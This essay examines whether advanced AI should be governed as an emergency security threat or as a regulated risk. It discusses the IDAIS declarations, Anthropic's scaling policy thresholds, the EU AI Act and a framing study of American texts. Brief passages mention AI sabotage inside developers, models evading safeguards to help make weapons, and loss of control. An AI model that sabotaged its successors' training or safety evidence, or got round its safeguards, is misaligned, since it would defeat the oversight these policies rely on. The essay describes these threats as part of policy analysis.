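The London declaration of 2026 addressed a nearer danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year groups with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously required a state. They asked governments to recognize this as a "common threat," expected biological misuse to follow, and put loss of control among the later challenges. They also described the danger as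 a national security issue. This fits Lewis-Jones's advice, since every state has its own reasons to stop such attacks. But the threat now comes partly from people, who are a more familiar target for security agencies than an uncontrolled machine.

Most of these proposals combine language about humanity's survival with tools of risk regulation, such as the "safety case," a developer's documented argument that a system is safe, which is common practice in other safety-critical industries. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports a clearer emergency demand from more than 1,000 experts and public figures, who want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) again presented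 AI and nuclear weapons as dangers to all humanity.

The governments that would have to act have given mixed signals. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing red lines. Xi Jinping has since mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a public speech, apparently for the first time. But in DigiChina's *Forum*, contributors doubt that he meant this as AI safety researchers do, and suggest that the Communist Party may be thinking more broadly of human judgment and power. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that in consultations before an international AI meeting in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments, the audience that Sears considered decisive, therefore seem less persuaded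 than the other groups.

Governments that describe AI threats in similar terms may still act differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that their rhetoric about AI threats converges while their practices remain fragmented. It attributes the difference to the institutions that turn the rhetoric into policy.

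### Why supporters want an emergency claim

Supporters argue that some measures require such large sacrifices that governments will adopt them only if they see advanced AI as a threat to all humanity. A moratorium on the most advanced AI would take income from companies, delay medical benefits and require each state to give up a possible military advantage. Those losses would be immediate, while the benefit would be a disaster that never happened. In ordinary politics, legislators can always ask for a slightly weaker rule, and each concession may look reasonable, but a claim that human survival is at stake gives them a reason not to bargain.

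A shared international project would require even more of states, because rivals would have to pool researchers, chips and secrets in one institution and stop comparable work at home. A government that sees AI as the basis of its national power is unlikely to agree, though supporters think it might if it believed no country could build the technology safely alone. Inspections raise a similar problem, because foreign officials would need access to data centers that states prefer to keep secret.

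An emergency claim may suit AI better than climate change. A ban on very large training runs would be fairly simple and directly affect few people, whereas stopping climate change requires long-term changes across whole economies. Leading AI companies have also publicly acknowledged that their technology could cause extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger later.

These points show why an emergency claim would help, but not that one is necessary. Governments can require registration, testing and incident reports through ordinary legislation. Futerman's argument about cost suggests that even a moratorium might be possible without an emergency. But where companies and governments already expect large gains, supporters are probably right that a permanent or worldwide ban would need a stronger justification than a normal weighing of costs and benefits.

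### Hobson and Corry's objections

Hobson and Corry accept that catastrophic dangers may need collective action, but they doubt that security politics becomes safe when the thing to be protected is "humanity" instead of the nation. Olaf Corry also developed the concept of riskification.

Hobson and Corry ask who speaks for humanity and whom the word includes. People have used "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude others, for instance by describing colonized peoples as savages who belonged to nature. Even a definition that includes everyone can hide that some people create more of a danger and others are more exposed to it. Hobson and Corry fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of the species and use emergency powers to enforce them. Past wars and interventions in the name of saving human life make this fear reasonable.

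A mild version of this objection applies to the AI dialogues. According to IDAIS, the scientists at the first one came from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Europe and Canada. That group makes sense if the aim is to influence the countries that build advanced AI, but it is much less representative of the people who would live under a global ban, including those in poorer countries who might lose a useful technology they had no part in developing.

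Hobson and Corry also doubt that the logic of national security can be applied unchanged to the whole planet. Modern ideas of national security developed around sovereign states, rival blocs and a division between "us" and "them." A planetary version could keep the secrecy, intelligence gathering and rule by a small security elite. It could also assume something like a world state that no one has agreed to create. They do not claim this must happen. They think Sears's proposal leaves open whether national security is obsolete or people only wish it were.

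Another objection draws on Corry's distinction between threats and risks. An emergency power aimed at a threat can end when the threat does. If governments use such powers against risks, they may find a new reason to keep them whenever someone imagines another way for things to go wrong. Hobson and Corry describe the result as a politics of "total risk-security," which could spread into every part of life.

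### The example of planetary surveillance

Their main example is the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom considers the possibility that a future invention will let small groups cause enormous destruction. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, for example, even a very small proportion of murderous people could devastate civilization. Governments would then need to stop almost every attack before it happened, and to cooperate closely enough that no country became a refuge for attackers. Bostrom discusses surveillance of nearly everyone as one way to prevent such attacks.

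Hobson and Corry present the paper as a warning that uncritical security thinking can lead to pervasive surveillance of the planet and preemptive policing of small details of life. They also read Bostrom as advocating urgent and extensive exceptional measures.

Bostrom's own position is more guarded. He presents the vulnerability as a hypothesis that may be false, and he doesn't claim that governments should install the surveillance system now. He treats the protection it would offer as a reason in its favor, one that is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He also acknowledges serious reasons against it, including that surveillance on this scale could help a despotic government prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life.

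Hobson and Corry's objection is still useful after this correction. A government could adopt Bostrom's argument and ignore his reservations, especially if it already wanted more surveillance. Even a small chance of such a large disaster could seem to justify almost any intrusion.

### How far mutual restraint answers the objections

Sears's defenders can reply that he wanted the opposite of a global police force. He criticized national security partly because it relies on military force and rivalry, and the restraint he preferred would apply first to the states with the most dangerous capabilities. The proposals from Beijing and Venice mostly follow this approach. They rely mainly on registration, audits and limits on developers, which would fall more heavily on the powerful than on ordinary citizens.

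This is a good answer to the charge that humanity securitization must copy the worst practices of national security, but it does less to show that governments would choose the restrained version. Sears himself says that the great powers decide what happens to a warning. Once they accept that humanity faces an emergency, they may prefer measures that also preserve their advantages. The United States and China could agree to stop everyone else from building advanced AI, keep building it themselves, and describe the arrangement as protection for humanity.

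An agreement between states to restrain AI can also require each government to impose controls at home. A treaty that limited a few enormous data centers might need inspectors and records of chip sales, but little surveillance of the public. If AI made dangerous biological or cyber tools cheap, as the London signatories fear, each government would have to watch many more people to keep its promise to the others. Mutual restraint is therefore a better answer to Hobson and Corry while dangerous AI remains expensive and easy to locate.

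The proposed ban on superintelligence would end once stated conditions were met, which partly addresses the worry about permanent powers. Someone credible would have to judge whether they had been met, since companies would have reason to declare a scientific consensus early and a security agency might never find the evidence sufficient. The emergency would be easier to end if the tests were published in advance and a body outside the agency decided when states had met them. This would also bring the arrangement closer to Corry's risk politics.

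## The case for governing AI as a risk, and for leaving it to ordinary politics

Supporters of risk framing would apply published tests to AI in general, without declaring an emergency. Governments would decide in advance how much danger is acceptable and keep developers well below that level. Other writers think AI needs no special status and would leave it to the laws, courts and agencies that handle other technologies.

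### From a hazard to a limit

Risk governance begins with a particular hazard and the conditions that make it possible. Suppose someone with little training wants to use AI to make a biological weapon. That person needs a model that can supply the necessary biological knowledge, a way around its safeguards, and a laboratory. A regulator can act on any of these conditions without knowing who the attacker would be.

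The regulator sets a tolerable level of danger and adds a safety margin, so that one mistaken test doesn't lead directly to disaster. Developers or inspectors monitor how close each new system comes to the limit. The regulator tightens the rules if the evidence gets worse and relaxes them if a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary.

Much of this method comes from nuclear engineering. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace it to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he equated with the routine risks of living.

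If an AI system could kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying from it would equal the yearly chance of the catastrophe. Starr's upper limit would therefore allow a 0.01 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 1 percent over a century. Many people would want a much stricter limit on extinction, because even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of humanity alive. But no existing test can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so AI rules mostly use thresholds for what a system can do.

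Starr also thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the danger and others should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both. In their view, talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has helped the companies replace established safety standards with looser ones.

### The method in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the full method. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the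 model from theft.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, state which they consider acceptable, and leave a margin for errors in their tests. They set these limits themselves, but the European AI Office can challenge them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

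President Biden's 2023 executive order covered much less. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government on training runs above 10^26 calculations, the results of their safety tests and their protection of model weights. This let officials monitor the most powerful models, but the order set no level of danger at which a company had to stop. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

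New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, so the state doesn't set its own limit on the risk a released model may pose.

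Laws like these build partly on company policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards when an AI system can do any of the following:

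- significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI itself

One sign of the last threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If better methods and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled rate would fit two years of growth into one, for about an 81-fold improvement.

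The limit that goes with these thresholds is expressed as an argument rather than a number. At the first weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The policy once set a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold, but Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure.

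Anthropic has tightened some rules and relaxed others. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had activated stronger safeguards in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological misuse. But in 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them.

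### Why supporters prefer risk governance

One advantage of risk governance, which humanity securitization shares, is that it doesn't require an enemy. A government that limits its own companies because their models could help people make weapons has no reason to rush them, and it would welcome the same limit in a rival country.

Risk governance can also work in the open. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders can compare what the company does with what it said it would do. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold.

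Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are among those who favor framing AI as a risk. Supporters also expect risk governance to last longer than an emergency, because it doesn't depend on people staying frightened. A regulator can relax a rule and later restore it without admitting that the danger was imaginary. But how long the rules last also depends heavily on their legal form. Trump could cancel Biden's executive order with a signature, whereas the European Union had to pass a new regulation just to postpone parts of the AI Act.

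### When competitors keep going

A company that obeys a limit is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment.

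Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

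The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the pledge's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

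Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. It will delay if the company has a clear lead and can't yet show that the catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, where a pause would hurt the company most. Outside these two cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

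Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't react badly at once.

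The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down before a law requires it. But it is weak evidence that developers will keep to limits under competition, because Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build its successor, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own.

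A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the commercial pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for such a law, with risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports many of these ideas but doubts that legislators could write a rule on risk reports that a determined company couldn't easily game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

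An American law can ease competition between American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones, so competition between states would remain. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

The European Union has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI, which can look like another retreat. The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products to August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Industry and member states had doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. According to Legal 500, the official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

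But the AI Act's "high-risk" category mostly covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk stayed in force. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the systemic-risk duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates and that the AI Office gained stronger powers to investigate and fine.

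Competition did affect how people discussed the change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness, though she thinks the AI Act demands too much and the postponement only bought time. The European case is therefore better evidence of slow administration than of a race weakening limits on dangerous models.

### Precaution without an end

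Barquet and colleagues' worry that precautions may spread across society has a precedent in counter-terrorism. *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007) examined how governments treated terrorism after September 11, 2001. Ordinary risk management, such as insurance, relies on past frequencies and accepts some losses. Terrorism could be catastrophic and nobody could calculate its likelihood, so governments added what Aradau and van Munster call precautionary risk. Officials aimed for zero risk, planned for the worst case and shifted the burden of proof onto suspects. This reasoning has no natural stopping point, and it supports surveillance of whole populations because anyone might turn out to be dangerous.

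Catastrophic AI risk is also very severe and hard to calculate, and some of the same methods have appeared. A developer that must argue its system is safe carries the burden of proof. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also uses automated filters to block dangerous requests and answers, which means checking the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

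Setting a tolerable level of risk is the best protection against endless precaution, because officials who want zero risk can always justify one more measure. A regulator with a stated limit should stop tightening the rules once the risk falls below it. It also matters who is under surveillance, since the employees who build the most dangerous models are a small group and can reasonably expect more scrutiny than the public.

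This protection works only if someone can show that a system is below the limit. Anthropic says its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, and Anthropic has kept its safeguards in place while this remains uncertain. That is sensible for one company's models, but if the tests never improve, a temporary precaution could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

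### How much time there is

Regulation may be too slow if the danger is near. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law will take full effect in 2028. Testing can also be slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but found that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

Forecasts from 2026 differ by decades. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving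 before 2100.

These forecasts concern different events. Clark's is about AI research, a single kind of work that is already done on computers. The institute asked about systems that outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which could take much longer. Clark also works for a company that sells AI, and may see its progress more clearly or more favorably than outsiders do. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

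If Clark is right, AI systems could be building their successors before the AI Act takes full effect. Regulators would then need limits that apply automatically when a test result passes a set threshold, like the tripwires the scientists in Venice proposed. Amodei's waiting period is a similar idea. Such limits could work quickly once they were law, but would be of little use if dangerous abilities appeared without warning or a company hid its results.

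If the institute's experts are right, an emergency that began in 2026, with its secrecy and special powers, might have to last more than 20 years. Governments can't tell which forecast is better, but they can pass conditional limits now without settling the question. An emergency would be much harder to justify if the danger turned out to be decades away.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects of AI to arrive much more slowly than new capabilities do, and they reject the view that an emergency is approaching. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. A model can improve within months, but hospitals, courts and factories need much longer to learn where it is reliable, reorganize people's work and satisfy regulators.

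They are especially doubtful about a catastrophic loss of control. They argue that a company won't give an AI system power over something important until the system has proved reliable in less important work, so one that interpreted its instructions disastrously would fail long before that point. Against misuse, they want defenses close to where the harm would occur. A model that writes a persuasive email can't determine whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, but an email provider's filter may still catch the fraud.

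Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers because this would concentrate power and make society depend on those developers never failing. Resilience is also an aim of riskification, so their policy overlaps with risk governance. But they see too little evidence of an AI catastrophe to justify drastic restrictions.

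Slow adoption would give little protection from a danger inside an AI company, because a developer can use a new model in its own research before any hospital or factory uses it. Anthropic's policy treats sabotage as most likely to matter first inside major AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about their safety.

The disagreement has since narrowed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several people behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed on transparency, audits, and the need for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Much of the dispute over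 whether AI needs special treatment is therefore about timing.

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organization that investigates automated decisions, objects to AGI-centered policy for moral reasons as well. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term dangers seriously, but they argue that multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives makes any present injustice look negligible. The estimate of that chance is only a summary of experts' opinions. Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower path to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against grave threats.

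These are good objections to arguments that depend on the distant future. But an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years would kill people who are alive now, so a government could treat it as very important without counting future generations. AlgorithmWatch also limits ordinary trade-offs by treating basic rights as something that benefits elsewhere can't outweigh, much as risk governance treats safety.

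Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, also for AlgorithmWatch, claims that AI executives talk about extinction to distract regulators from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act. He adds that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it.

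This sequence is suspicious, but it doesn't establish why the executives or von der Leyen acted as they did. Many of the people who warn about extinction, including the academics at the IDAIS meetings, don't run AI companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for distraction among the public in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. But officials don't have the time and money to act on every concern, so Kayser-Bril could still be right about them.

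### Which dangers move the public

In ordinary politics, a danger gets attention partly because voters demand it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

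Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times. The survey ran online on October 20 and 21, 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results don't match the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme in every group.

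The organizations behind the test had an interest in the result. The Centre for Future Generations wrote *From catastrophic to concrete* with the Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, and Blue State, a campaign agency. The paper starts from the position that the public needs mobilizing and recommends campaigns about everyday harms, the kind of work that Seismic and Blue State do. However, the researchers describe their method in detail and acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

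The method also compares messages only with each other, so it can't show how many people would sign a petition, or whether even the best message would persuade them to. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could change the theme's average a lot, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health by lowering its average. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with political action, which weakens the claim that concern about jobs would mobilize them.

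Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons are a catastrophic danger too, so people may be less put off by catastrophe than by a danger they can't picture. The test is also little evidence of how officials would respond. A general or a president might find a warning about extinction more persuasive than one about jobs, and a securitizing move aimed at them doesn't need a popular campaign.

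Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will eventually reduce catastrophic ones. A legislature that reacts to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later apply these measures to more dangerous systems. But they admit that a campaign might achieve only an age limit for chatbots, which wouldn't stop a company from training a model it couldn't control.

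## Whether the description or the thing protected matters more

Critics of treating AI as a national emergency disagree about why doing so is dangerous. Hobson and Corry distrust the language of threat and emergency itself, so they think much of the problem would remain even if the aim were to protect humanity rather than the nation. Sears thought this change in what is protected could decide the outcome.

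The disagreement affects what a scientist should tell a president about AI. If Hobson and Corry are right, she should hesitate to call AI an emergency, no matter who is in danger. If Sears is right, she can call it an emergency, but she must make clear that it endangers everyone and that a rival state is not the main problem.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly disagree with both. They studied how speakers in American texts described AI and what those speakers wanted to protect. They argue that the description of the threat and the measures a government chooses matter more than whose survival is at stake.

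### How the study worked

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells required each of their 25 texts to come through an established channel, such as an official report, and from someone with power or recognized expertise. The news articles came from CNN and *The New York Times*. For the government texts, they searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. They also included texts that complicated or contradicted their expectations.

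The researchers then used the program Atlas.ti to label passages with 30 codes, some of which they added after an initial reading. The program counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together, and the researchers interpreted the counts by reading the passages in context. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, compared with 575 for "militarization" and 457 for "regulation".

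Explicit threat language and urgent calls for action were signs of threat framing, while discussion of underlying causes, everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation was a sign of risk framing.

### Four combinations

Several of the texts about the nation were official reports. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, published an interim report in 2019, and the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* in 2020. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found threat framing in both, and in "Situational Awareness" and Project 2025, a policy agenda from more than a hundred conservative organizations. Their descriptions are clear enough to fill a two-by-two table, though they don't present their results in one.

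| | Protecting the nation | Protecting humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat framing** | National Security Commission on AI, interim report; Congressional Research Service report; "Situational Awareness"; Project 2025 | Center for AI Safety statement on extinction |
| **Risk framing** | President Biden's 2023 executive order | International Dialogues on AI Safety statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice |

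Some of these classifications are debatable. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't call for exceptional action, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as threat framing because it warns of extinction, treats the matter as urgent and compares AI with nuclear war.

They place the International Dialogues under risk framing because they read the scientists as wanting governments to manage AI without extraordinary measures. But they also argue that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability level. The Beijing statement could belong in the row above because of its registration rules and trade penalties. The two entries under humanity may therefore differ less than they appear to in the table.

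Aschenbrenner's essay is hard to classify for another reason. He wants to protect the "free world," which is larger than a nation but smaller than humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the essay as a case of national securitization because in it the United States represents the free world and China is the main threat.

### Two ways of protecting the nation

The most useful comparison is between the commission's report and Biden's order, because both name national security as something to protect. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of codings in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. A government can evidently talk about protecting the nation without using mainly military language.

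The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the code "adversary" only 255 times across all 25 texts, so they can't have coded every mention of China that way. The Congressional Research Service report was even more military, with "militarization" making up 43.7 percent of its codings.

These differences may have little to do with a free choice of framing. A commission on national security has to write about defense, while an executive order tells agencies what to do, so it naturally contains many rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such mandates shape how each institution describes AI. They also suggest politics matters, since most of the threat-framed official texts date from Donald Trump's first term and risk framing was more common under Biden. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the government's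 own use of AI mostly used the language of risk. The commission also wrote four years before Biden's order, when AI systems were much less capable.

### Which words appeared together

The study's counts of paired codes allow another comparison.

| Code | Times with "militarization" | Times with "regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary** | 18 | 1 |
| **Threat** | 11 | 7 |
| **Risk** | 27 | 66 |
| **Catastrophic** | 0 | 19 |

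"Regulation" accounts for about 71 percent of each row's combined pairings for "risk," 39 percent for "threat," 100 percent for "catastrophic" and about 5 percent for "adversary." The difference between "catastrophic" and "adversary" was therefore much larger than the difference between "risk" and "threat." Writers could use the word "threat" and still discuss regulation, but they almost never discussed it when they mentioned an adversary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't draw this inference themselves.

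This seems to support the view that the description matters most, because "adversary" and "catastrophic" describe a danger rather than the thing in danger. But Sears could also cite these figures. The scientists who repeatedly used "catastrophic" wanted to protect humanity, while the texts most concerned with adversaries were about protecting the nation. The counts are also so small that a few documents may have supplied most of them.

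### What the study cannot establish

The researchers chose only 25 texts, all for their prominence, so the percentages describe those texts and not American debate as a whole. The sample also makes it hard to tell whether people's positions depended on what they wanted to protect or on who they were. In the table, every text about humanity comes from a group led or supported by scientists, and all the official texts are about the nation. Scientists might favor cooperation because of their profession, whatever they wanted to protect.

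The study used the word "regulation" to help identify risk framing, so the word's frequency in risk-framed texts can't show that risk framing causes regulation. It also didn't measure whether governments later chose restraint or racing.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also report no check on whether another person would have coded the texts the same way. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), language models sorted 883 AI policy documents and disagreed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security." This gives some reason for concern because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had to draw a similar boundary, though people may do better than those models.

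The results may not apply outside the United States. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* maps the connections between words in American, European and Chinese official texts from 2023 to 2025, and finds that ideas such as safety belong to different frameworks in each place. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the dangers include violations of fundamental rights. A code that identifies risk framing in American texts could mean something else in European or Chinese ones. The American sample also includes Chinese and European scientists, through the International Dialogues.

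### When national security helps everyone

The argument that the thing protected matters less than the description depends on how national and global security affect each other. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains why the Copenhagen School expected most security politics to take place between states and similar groups. Such groups can easily present each other as threats, while a speaker trying to protect individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience. A rival also gives people a clearer sense of who "we" are, which humanity as a whole lacks.

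Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a distinction between positive and negative linkage from the same article. Linkage is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what needs protection, so that one state's efforts can also protect the others. It is negative when states see each other as the threat, because what one state does to protect itself then endangers another.

The paper's example of positive linkage is safeguards against biological misuse. Suppose the United States decides that terrorists might use AI to design a biological weapon and calls this a threat to national security. The government could make developers limit what their models can do in biology and require stricter screening of DNA sequences that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. American officials would be acting to protect Americans, but people in China would be safer too. Chinese officials might want similar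 rules for their own reasons, since no government wants private groups to be able to use force on that scale.

National measures might lead to international ones. A government can act within its own borders sooner than it can negotiate a treaty, then negotiate over the dangers it can't handle alone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons, which they say states gave up for national security reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued its program, which weakens the example.

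Protecting model weights is harder to classify. The US government might make AI companies improve their cybersecurity so that China can't copy their most advanced models. This policy treats China as an adversary, which is characteristic of negative linkage. But it would also make it harder for terrorists to steal a dangerous model, and it might slow the spread of capabilities that nobody can control. Chinese citizens would gain some of that protection even though the policy was directed against their government.

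This example supports only part of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' claim. It shows that a measure can help everyone even when its supporters want to protect one nation. But the same measure can also help everyone when its supporters describe the danger as a rival state, so in this case the description matters no more than the thing protected. Few would dispute that the effects depend on the measure itself, and Sears would probably agree, but he wanted to know what leads governments to choose one measure over another.

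### Where Sears still disagrees

Sears's theory is closer to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' than his emphasis on humanity suggests. In the summary of his thesis, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he defines a security narrative as a way of framing the object to be protected, the threat and the necessary measures together. He also blamed failed warnings on fear of a rival, so his account already includes how the threat is described as well as what is protected.

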